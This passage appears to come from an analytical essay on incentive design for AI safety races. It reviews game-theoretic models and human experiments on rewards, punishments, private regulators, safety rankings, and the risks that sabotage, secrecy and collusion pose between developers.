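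The phrase "for their own good" matters because the model measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the racers share the damage from a disaster, but neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race. A technology with a one-in-five chance of disaster falls in what they call the innovation zone, where they advise against restraint. The thresholds show when developers need an outside push to do what is best for them as a group, and the public could reasonably want safety at much lower levels of risk.

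Tests with people give the model only partial support. The 338 participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* played a version of this game with s at 1.5. They chose the unsafe option about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although 60 per cent is inside the original model's dilemma zone and 90 per cent is above it.

### Speeding up the safe and slowing down the unsafe

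*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds rewards and punishments to this race. Developers reward or punish their rivals by changing the rivals' speed instead of using money. A punishing developer always plays SAFE and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities. A rewarding developer also plays SAFE and speeds up any rival that played SAFE in that round, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows down the developer that takes it.

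Punishment is more powerful than reward in the dilemma zone. It can reduce unsafe behaviour even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. In the extreme case, both stop completely and neither wins the prize. Unsafe developers can then no longer profit from meeting a punisher, so safety has the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow down the giver. If a reward makes the recipient faster by 1 and the giver slower by 0.5, and s is 1.5, rewarding developers have the advantage over unsafe ones when the risk is above 0.67. For safe developers that give no rewards, the threshold is 0.78. But a safe developer does even better if it accepts rewards and never gives any, so rewarding developers remain rare. This is a good reason for an outside sponsor to pay for rewards, because a sponsor isn't in the race and can't fall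 behind by helping a developer.

In the study, rewards are preferable when the risk is unclear because, unlike effective punishment, they don't slow developers down in the innovation zone, where developers earn the most by moving fast. This conclusion again depends on leaving the public out of the calculation. If a disaster would hurt many outsiders, avoiding it is worth a little unnecessary caution.

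Both incentives depend on whether a developer was safe, not whether it was safer than its rival. In practice, the closest equivalent of the reward would be faster approval for every developer that meets a standard.

These results also assume that every developer is equally likely to race against every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks instead. This changed little when each developer had four neighbours, but unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The researchers suggest that a regulator could therefore influence a whole industry through a small number of its members. However, their simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 developers, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. With so few companies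 to imitate one another, a single one that refuses to follow the others could decide the outcome.

### Paying private regulators

All these schemes need someone to find out which developers are acting unsafely. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how to pay for this in a regulatory market, where a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check that they meet them. Competition among the regulators should encourage better inspection methods, but good inspection is expensive, and a government may not be able to tell a good regulator from a poor one.

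In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good inspection. The AI companies see this choice and then decide how safe to be. Good inspection costs the regulator 1 and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while poor inspection costs nothing extra and catches none. A company that the regulator catches must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch discourages inspection, even though the government pays only for results. Companies behave well when they see a good regulator, so a good regulator has nobody to catch and never earns back its investment. Regulators learn to spend less on inspection, and companies then learn that they can be unsafe.

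Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns under each system when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good inspection | Bounty, poor inspection | Vigilant, good inspection | Vigilant, poor inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
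| Safe only if inspection is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The top row, where companies respond to the quality of inspection, matters most. There, a good regulator loses 1 under bounties but earns 0.2 under vigilant incentives, while a poor one earns nothing under either. Vigilant incentives make good inspection worthwhile as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of inspecting well. If poor regulators sometimes catch offenders, the payment must be even larger, because they will sometimes keep it too. With two unsafe companies to catch and a 50% chance of catching each, a poor regulator would keep the payment a quarter of the time, and the minimum payment would rise from 1 to 1.33.

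Vigilant incentives reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, as the bottom row shows. Once all companies are reliably safe, a regulator can save money by inspecting badly and still collect 1.2. Some regulators in the simulation do become complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns for a while.

The proposal also depends on the government being able to discover what its regulators missed, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge would require it to monitor AI companies independently. Private regulators would therefore save the government less than they appear to, although it might manage with occasional checks or with investigations after accidents. Private firms may also be reluctant to become regulators if missing one problem would cost them their fee.

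The market leaves more unsafe companies in the dilemma zone than a single government regulator that is equally good at detection would, but it interferes less where the risk is low. Unlike the earlier race models, this one has a version that includes harm to the public. When that harm is large, for example a fifth of the benefits of having the technology early, over-regulation becomes less of a concern and paying regulators more becomes worthwhile.

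Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if regulators gain trust and future work mainly by exposing unsafe companies. People who compile a safety ranking could have the same incentive, since a scandal attracts more attention than a list of companies that behaved well. Steady funding would reduce that incentive, especially if the compilers would lose the funding when a company they had praised turned out to have hidden something serious.

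### Later models

Work since 2023 has concentrated on whether anyone can tell good conduct from bad. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators together and concludes that regulators need incentives too. Safe development can't take hold if careful regulators look the same as ones that cut corners. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide repeatedly whether to trust a developer or check on it, and whether developers are safe depends largely on how easy it is to check. This is encouraging for rankings, because a good one makes checking easy even if it carries no prize. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators to the model as a source of such information.

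It is less clear how users should respond to what they learn. The 2024 model favours conditional trust, where users trust developers only if the regulators are effective. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) replaced the simulated players with language models and found that incentives worked when users trusted fully, but that conditional trust could undermine cooperation. The language models were also more pessimistic than the standard theory predicts. They may be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading models played the race game from the human experiment and chose more extreme strategies than people did.

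Other recent models show how a well-meant policy can backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a special use. According to Bornstein and colleagues, it shows that regulation can backfire if it applies to only one of the companies but can improve safety if it applies to both. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines a subsidy for companies that report hazards. A modest subsidy reduces the risk of an accident if the reporting company has little to lose from one, because the company would otherwise give too few warnings. If the company already has enough to lose, any subsidy increases the risk.

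Developers may also slow down without any reward. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), modelled two companies that can race, pause or choose any speed in between, while the safe level of capability rises over time. A disaster would end both companies' profits for good. If the danger is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and there is an equilibrium in which the leader moves a certain distance beyond the safe level, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Faster progress in safety makes this restraint easier to sustain. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, so a sponsor might do more good by paying for safety research and disclosure than by rewarding whichever company comes first.

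### Adding a reward for rank to the race

CIRCA rewards rank without modelling a race, and the models of Han and Bova don't reward rank, but a simple calculation can add such a reward to their race. In the race with a 60 per cent risk of disaster, a developer gains 10 by cutting corners against a safe rival and 30 by doing so against an unsafe one. Suppose a sponsor again transfers R from the less safe developer to the safer one. Both developers pay deposits in advance, so even one ruined by a disaster can cover the transfer. Both will choose safety if R is above 30. If R is between 10 and 30, the game becomes a stag hunt.

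The reward must be larger when the risk is lower. At a risk of 40 per cent, which is still in the dilemma zone, the two gains from cutting corners are 40 and 45, so R must exceed 45, or almost half of the final prize. Developers that worry less about disaster need a stronger reason to be careful, so a sponsor would have to pay them more.

A fixed fine of the same size on every unsafe developer would work just as well as the transfer, because the race model has only two levels of safety and a safe developer can't become safer. The claimed advantage of ranking is that it keeps developers improving beyond any fixed level. Testing that claim would require a model with both a race and many levels of safety.

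## The objection that winning the race is worth more than any ranking

A developer that cuts corners loses its place in a safety ranking but improves its chance of winning the race. Critics of relative rewards argue that winning is worth so much more than a good rank that no realistic reward could keep a developer careful.

Whether they are right depends on three quantities. V is how much more the developer gets by winning the race than by losing it. D is the amount by which cutting corners raises its chance of winning. C is what the developer itself stands to lose from the extra risk of disaster that it creates. The developer gains D × V − C by cutting corners, so it stays safe only if L, the cost of losing its rank, is at least as large:

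L ≥ D × V − C

In the two-developer game, this gain was 2 against a safe rival, which is why R had to exceed 2.

Suppose that winning is worth $1 trillion, that cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning from 30 to 35 per cent, and that the developer ignores the risk of disaster, so C is zero. To deter it from cutting corners, losing its rank must cost it at least $50 billion. A reward of $100 million would offset an increase of only 0.01 of a percentage point in its chance of winning. If each month of delay reduced that chance by one point, $100 million would offset about seven hours of delay.

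A V of $1 trillion is plausible. In October 2025, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $500 billion. That price averages over futures in which the company wins and futures in which it loses, whereas V is the difference in its value between the two. If the buyers thought OpenAI had a one-in-three chance of winning and would be worth $200 billion if it lost, they were valuing it at $1.1 trillion if it won, which makes V $900 billion.

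Safety grants are tiny by comparison. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, offered about $40 million in its 2025 call for technical research. When V is $1 trillion, that would offset a drop of 0.004 percentage points in the chance of winning. The $250,000 awarded by the SafeBench competition would offset a drop of one in four million.

But the formula applies to each precaution separately, and some precautions hardly slow a developer down. If publishing test results takes one employee a few days, D is close to zero and a modest prize could persuade a developer to do it. A prize that size isn't enough for precautions that take months, such as holding back a finished model until researchers understand a worrying result.

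Faster approval, by contrast, reduces D. If thorough testing takes three weeks and a regulator lets the top-ranked developer release its model three weeks sooner than it otherwise could, D falls to about zero, however large V is. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but only a regulator that already has the power to delay releases can use it.

### Rivalry and the number of teams

The size of the gap that a reward must fill depends on the kind of race. Much of the later theory builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s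 and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care who succeeds.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. These three terms are D, V and C. They balance when

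s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose full safety without any reward.

The model also shows how large L would have to be. Suppose there are two teams, both fully safe, with μ and e at 1, and a successful AI is worth $1 trillion to the team that builds it. If one team cuts its safety to 80 per cent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 per cent, which is worth $180 billion. But it now has a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, which is an expected loss of $136 billion. Its net gain is $44 billion, and no other cut would gain it noticeably more, so a penalty of about that size would remove the incentive to cut safety. With five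 teams, the penalty would have to be about $159 billion, because a team that is less likely to win gives up less by taking risks.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the slightest lead decides the race. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, blames this assumption for the steep fall in safety, since a tiny cut can turn certain defeat into certain victory. In a race that also involves luck, a developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

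(proportional fall in its chance of a safe outcome) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < (share of expected value it loses if its rival wins)

Suppose a developer can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent (a rise of one tenth) by letting its chance of a safe outcome fall from 90 to 85.5 per cent (a fall of one twentieth). The left side is then 0.5. If a rival's victory is worth nothing to the developer, the right side is 1, so it should cut corners. If it expects to get 60 per cent as much from a rival's victory as from its own, the right side is 0.4, so it should not cut corners.

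### Racing at a loss

A developer may keep racing even when it expects racing to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

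A firm may stay in the race because a disaster would harm it even if it dropped out. Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would set each of them back 200. If both race, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent, and each firm expects to lose 50. If one drops out, the other can be more careful and the chance falls to 30 per cent, but the firm that left can no longer win the prize and expects to lose 60. So it stays in, although both would be better off if neither raced. A reward worth more than 10 would persuade one firm to leave, and the other would carry on alone.

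The model also gives a reason to doubt that the reward should be cash. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes a disaster less likely when there are few firms, because they spend some of the money on safety, but more likely when there are many. A grant that the safest developer could spend as it liked might therefore increase the risk of disaster when many firms are competing.

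*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about the United States and China. In its model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a fixed cost and takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If the system isn't safe, both states suffer the same ruin. Because ruin is equally bad for a state whether it leads or follows, it doesn't affect the state's choice between the two.

Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion, that the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and that ruin would cost each state $10 trillion. A state prefers leading to following if the prize exceeds $125 billion, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds about $2.6 trillion. Tan calls the range between those two figures the suicide region, where each state rushes to deploy although it expects to lose by doing so. Making ruin ten times worse would raise the second figure and leave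 the first unchanged. A penalty for deploying first would have to reach $2 trillion to close the region in this example.

In the formula, C counts only the risk that a state's own action adds, so it is zero even for a state that is terrified of disaster. This is correct if the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. But Tan himself assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with time spent on safety research, so a state that deploys early when its rival would have waited does add to the danger, and its C is above zero. His result therefore describes a state that already expects its rival not to wait.

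Tan adds that a state or company that thinks it is safer than its rival has an additional reason to hurry, equal to the cost of ruin multiplied by the difference in safety. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, the additional reason is worth $1 trillion in the example above. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have used this reasoning to justify their work. A safety ranking could strengthen it for the top-ranked developer, by independently confirming that the others are more dangerous, and weaken it for everyone else.

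### When disaster would cost the developer too

The disagreement over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma is largely about how large C is. If C is small, a competitor does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the term in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this description, arguing that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so that racing is not in a competitor's own interest.

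In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, Ord uses a simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because all of them have better options. One is to decide at random who drops out. Suppose two equal developers face a 50 per cent chance of disaster if they race for a prize of 100. Each expects 25. If they instead toss a coin and the winner proceeds alone, with time to reduce the chance of disaster to 5 per cent, each expects 47.5 before the toss. They could also agree to cooperate on only part of the work, for example by publishing their safety research.

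These options show that a reckless race wastes value for everyone in it, but developers might still enter one, because the loser of the toss could get more by restarting the race than by keeping its word.

Fudenberg and Koh offer a more exact test in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop, and a disaster would end the profits of both. If another month of work raises a firm's future profits by 3 per cent and carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If the chance of disaster is 4 per cent, the firm prefers to stop as long as its rival does too. This second case is a stag hunt, in which a developer needs assurance that its rival will stop more than it needs a prize.

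Some leaders talk as if they were in the second situation. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Such statements are weak evidence of a large C, because leaders can make them while giving up little. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), firms may support common rules because the rules relieve them of pressure from rivals.

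The argument that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma is a good reason to hope for restraint, but it gives little reason to expect small rewards to work, even if developers fear disaster. In the first example, D × V was $50 billion, so a reward of $100 million changes the developer's decision only if C lies between $49.9 billion and $50 billion. If C is lower, the reward is too small, and if C is higher, the developer would have been careful anyway. If C were equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 billion, the reward would change the decision one time in a thousand.

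A ranking is more useful for making commitments credible. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convince its rivals it will go slowly leads them to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

Judges who verified such commitments would have to work quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because no firm can expect its rival to respond in time if it stops first. A ranking published once or twice a year would be slow for this industry. But faster news can also backfire, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

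Another option is to lower V rather than raise L. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the Armstrong model. Because losers also value the causes that receive the money, the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, which lowers the effective enmity. If the winner gives away half the prize, and every developer values the donations half as much as its own profits, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.67. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 2, this cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 30 per cent.

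Developers often gain by joining, especially when the race is dangerous. But they have to trust the winner to pay, and a company with that much money and power might be able to obstruct the courts.

### What rivals know about each other

Judges who rank developers by safety learn a lot about how capable the developers' models are, and some of this information may reach competitors. In the Armstrong model, such information is harmful. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

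| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is small, the top team has to take large risks to stay in front. Teams that know nothing about capability can't tell whether the race is close.

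Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that this result depends on how reliably a small lead wins the race. In their version, which also includes luck, competitors take fewer safety risks when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close. If a small lead almost guarantees victory, the second effect is stronger and public information is more dangerous than private information, but if luck matters more, public information is often safer.

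They take a historical example from the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged more calculations and tests. The United States pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

Secrecy looks worse still in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other over time. A firm that hides its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break a mutual slowdown. In the Armstrong model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they know to reward a rival's restraint. Real developers make such choices repeatedly, which favours openness.

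Some disclosures do speed up competitors, however. OpenAI reported that it began concentrated work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* examines the same effect in warnings about dangerous capabilities. Outsiders learn from a warning what to defend against, but competitors can also infer that the company has made progress.

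Within a certain range, doubling what a company gains by issuing a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes a rival speed up, so rivals speed up four times as often. The companies with the most to lose from rivals speeding up are also the most likely to keep quiet. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce how much each public warning speeds up rivals. Judges who want evidence of dangerous capabilities should therefore probably collect it in confidence and publish only its effect on the developer's grade.

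### Developers that fall behind

A developer that is losing the race may be the hardest to influence. When teams in the Armstrong model know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 75 per cent, while one with 0.5 chooses 25 per cent. Emery and colleagues also find that laggards cut more corners.

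*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested this with people. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a version of Han's race model. A safe move again covered 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. The unsafe move also earned more immediately, for example 2.4 units instead of 1 when the rival played safe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

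A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The more often the player had chosen the unsafe move, the more likely this was, up to a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the main analysis, which covers 2,888 choices by 338 people from the second round onwards, players chose the unsafe move 58 per cent of the time.

Neither prediction the researchers registered in advance held up. The results were similar at 60 and 90 per cent, and players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict what they did in the race. The findings about rivals and falling behind come from later, exploratory analysis.

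The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice in that analysis. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 70 per cent. Falling behind had a smaller and much less certain effect. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, which would turn 50 per cent into 57. This estimate only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and lost it when the researchers left out how each player had started the game.

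After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead tended to play less safely. A simpler analysis that ignored such combinations found, if anything, slightly more unsafe play among those in front. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support.

The rules of the game may also have encouraged players who were behind to gamble. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player with little hope of catching up had little to lose, and C in the formula was close to zero for that player. A real catastrophe would also hurt the company in last place, although a lawsuit or a scandal might resemble the game's setbacks if it hurts a large company more than a struggling one.

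The experiment contained no safety ranking, and a developer can be last in the race but first in a safety ranking. But the models and, more weakly, the experiment suggest that a developer behind in the race needs a larger reward to stay careful. If it also ranks low on safety, a fine for last place will probably influence it more than a prize for first.

The stronger finding, about the rival's last move, matters for how judges report their results. News that a competitor has cut corners could lead others to do the same, while news that competitors are being careful could calm the race. But the researchers warn that these findings are only associations, because each move depends on everything both players did before it.

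### Developers outside the ranking

A ranking can't deter a developer that doesn't care where it places. For such a developer L is zero, so it cuts corners whenever D × V exceeds C. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. It warns that those willing to abandon safety may finish first. The survey is old, though, and gives little evidence of how many of these projects could compete with the leading companies.

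Outsiders can also make the developers inside the scheme less willing to take part. Suppose two ranked developers each have a 45 per cent chance of winning and an outsider has 10 per cent. If both ranked developers slow down, the outsider's chance rises to 20 per cent and each of theirs falls to 40 per cent. Each loses five percentage points, worth $50 billion when V is $1 trillion. A transfer between the two doesn't make up for this loss, because they tie in the ranking.

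Suspicion of an outsider can be enough to cause disaster. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that think their rival may never stop, whatever the danger. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are reasonable. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

How far behind the outsiders are therefore matters a great deal. Tan argues that a leader that can verify its rival is far from being able to deploy AGI can ignore the competition for a time and concentrate on safety. Near the end of the race, information about a rival's progress becomes dangerous, because a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. Even an outsider with no chance of winning can do harm. Emery and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the loser's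 system, partly because losers tend to be less careful and partly because each competitor relies on the others' precautions.

A sponsor can influence some foreign developers by making something they want, such as government contracts or permission to sell in a large market, depend on the ranking. This works on a company that hopes to sell its models abroad, but not on a project that a government funds for its own use, because that project doesn't need foreign customers.

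## The objection that rewarding rank encourages harmful behaviour

A reward large enough to influence AI developers could also make them behave worse. In the two-developer game, the only way to win R is to be safe while the rival isn't. Real developers could also win by hiding useful methods or damaging a rival's reputation, and they could avoid losing by agreeing not to try very hard.

### Keeping safety research secret

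Suppose A and B both score 70 on a safety test, and A discovers a training method that would add 10 points to either developer's score. If A keeps the method secret, it wins R by 80 points to 70. If A publishes it, both score 80, which is safer for the public, but A doesn't win R. Under an absolute reward, A would lose nothing by sharing the method, because B's score has no effect on whether A passes.

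There is some evidence that employees respond to this kind of incentive. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) describes a survey by Drago and Garvey in which workers helped each other less where promotion incentives were strong, but notes that answers to such sensitive questions may be biased.

AI developers already share some safety work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced an information-sharing agreement the same year, though it has published few details. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that developers could also report accidents to each other and pool computing power for safety tests. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements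 between competitors, may be holding them back even where the fear is unfounded. Rewarding rank would give developers another reason to withhold safety information from each other.

The obvious reply is to give points for sharing. If judges add 2 points for publishing the method, A wins by 82 to 80 and keeps R. The bonus has to be larger if the method would put B ahead. If B had started at 75, it would reach 85 with A's method, so A would share only for a bonus of more than 5 points. Refusing the method wouldn't help B, because A would then win by 80 to 75 even without the bonus.

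Judges should probably give the points for methods that rivals adopt, since a developer can publish any number of papers that nobody uses. But developers that meet regularly to exchange safety methods may find it easier to agree on how little safety to provide. *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in laboratory experiments, where firms allowed to cooperate in one market sometimes stopped competing on price in another.

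### Spite and sabotage

When rewards depend on rank, lowering a rival's score is as good as raising one's own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* illustrates this with tournaments between computer programs. Suppose a program can secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any itself. Its programmer has no reason to use this ability if the prize depends only on the program's own points, but would even give up a few points to use it if the prize depends on rank.

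The incentive to harm rivals is strongest with two contestants, because one's loss is always the other's gain. In a large field, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two contestants could realistically come first, they have as much reason to harm each other as if they were the only two contestants. This is worrying for AI, where only a handful of developers could plausibly come first. They could exaggerate faults in each other's models, lobby the judges or hire away a rival's safety team.

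Harbring and Irlenbusch tested how people respond to such incentives, using 336 students. In each group, one played an employer and three played workers, who chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage the other two. The worker with the highest output received a larger wage. For every 100 points added to the gap between the winning and losing wages, effort rose by about 11 units and sabotage by about 4. Because each worker was sabotaged by two others, this cancelled nearly three-quarters of the extra effort, and output rose by only about 3 units.

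Average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1 when the instructions called it "sabotage" instead of describing it neutrally. It fell to 4.4 when employers and workers could exchange messages, partly because many groups agreed on equal wages, which eliminated the contest. A sponsor that wants to keep the contest could at least publish a code of conduct that names false accusations and similar tactics as sabotage.

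Even the expectation of sabotage can do damage. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend half an hour preparing letters and stuffing them into envelopes. Everyone received $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some groups the best worker also won $25, and in some of these, workers' assessments of each other's work helped decide both pay and the prize. A postal worker independently checked all the envelopes.

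| Scheme | Good envelopes per person | Amount credited by other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per envelope | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Prize, supervisor judges | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Prize, other workers help judge | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The prize raised students' output slightly when a supervisor judged the work. When other students had a say in the judging, output fell below its level with no prize, and a rival's output was put at zero in nine assessments. Only 60 per cent of the students in these groups expected an honest count, and this distrust statistically accounted for the fall in output. A developer that expects rivals to talk down its safety work might similarly do less of it.

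The experiment is a good argument against letting developers judge each other, as the hackathon proposal for a United States agency would. An independent panel would reduce the problem, provided its members don't work for or own shares in the companies they judge.

But some attacks on rivals are useful. If A tries to discredit B by revealing that B's model will help people make a biological weapon, the public benefits. Judges could accept such evidence if they reproduce the result themselves before changing a score, and could deduct points for accusations that prove false.

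The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests another solution, which is to split contestants into two groups. Each contestant plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so nobody gains by harming an opponent. Nobody can keep AI developers apart in the market, but a sponsor could let them test only models from the other group. Outsiders might still combine the two rankings into one, which would restore the incentive to harm opponents wherever prestige matters more than the official prize.

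### Agreeing to stay equally lax

In the original game, two developers that both cut corners get 2 each, so they gain nothing by colluding. Suppose instead that each gets 4, perhaps because most of the harm falls on the public. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B stays safe | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays safe** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1 + R, B gets 5 − R |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 5 − R, B gets 1 + R | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

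If its rival is careless, A now does better by staying safe only if 1 + R exceeds 4. An R above 3 therefore makes safety dominant, and both developers get 3. But both would get 4 if they agreed to cut corners, because they would tie and the sponsor would transfer nothing.

Each developer would be tempted to break this agreement. When R is 3.5, a developer that stays safe while its partner cuts corners gets 4.5 instead of 4. But if the contest takes place every year and the betrayal ends the agreement, the developer gains 0.5 once and then loses 1 every year. When R is 10, it gains 7, and the yearly losses take seven years to cancel that gain. A large reward thus makes collusion harder to sustain, though developers would still be tempted to collude.

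Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) found in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* that an incentive that is better in theory can lead to worse collusion. Pairs of students ran two regulated monopolies for 50 rounds. For some pairs, each firm's price limit equalled the other firm's cost, as Shleifer recommended. For the rest, the limit was the average of both firms' costs. Without collusion, Shleifer's rule should produce the best possible outcome for society, and the average should do slightly worse.

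The reverse happened. Under Shleifer's rule, 56 per cent of pairs colluded perfectly in more than half the rounds, compared with fewer than 20 per cent under the average. Society received 76 per cent of the maximum benefit under Shleifer's rule and 88 per cent under the average. Firms that competed under Shleifer's rule earned very little, so they had more to gain by colluding. Potters and colleagues also suggest that the rule made cooperation easier to recognise, because a firm that let its own costs rise helped only its partner. A sponsor comparing only two AI developers may therefore do better to include each developer's own score in its yardstick, even though this weakens the incentive.

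People in larger groups can also hold back their effort. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (*Relative and Absolute Incentives*, 2004) studied 142 fruit pickers on a British farm that paid them according to how their output compared with the average in their field. When the farm switched to paying by the kilogram, productivity rose by at least 50 per cent. Under the first scheme, each fast picker reduced everyone else's pay, and people picked more slowly when more of their friends were in the field. The average group had over 40 people, far more than the number of leading AI developers.

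*Social preferences and the response to incentives* (Rasul, Barankay and Bandiera, 2005), a later version of the study, reports that workers held back only when they could watch each other, so kindness alone doesn't explain why they did it. This is a problem for judges, because detailed public scores help customers see which developer is careful but also help developers check that nobody is breaking an agreement to be lax.

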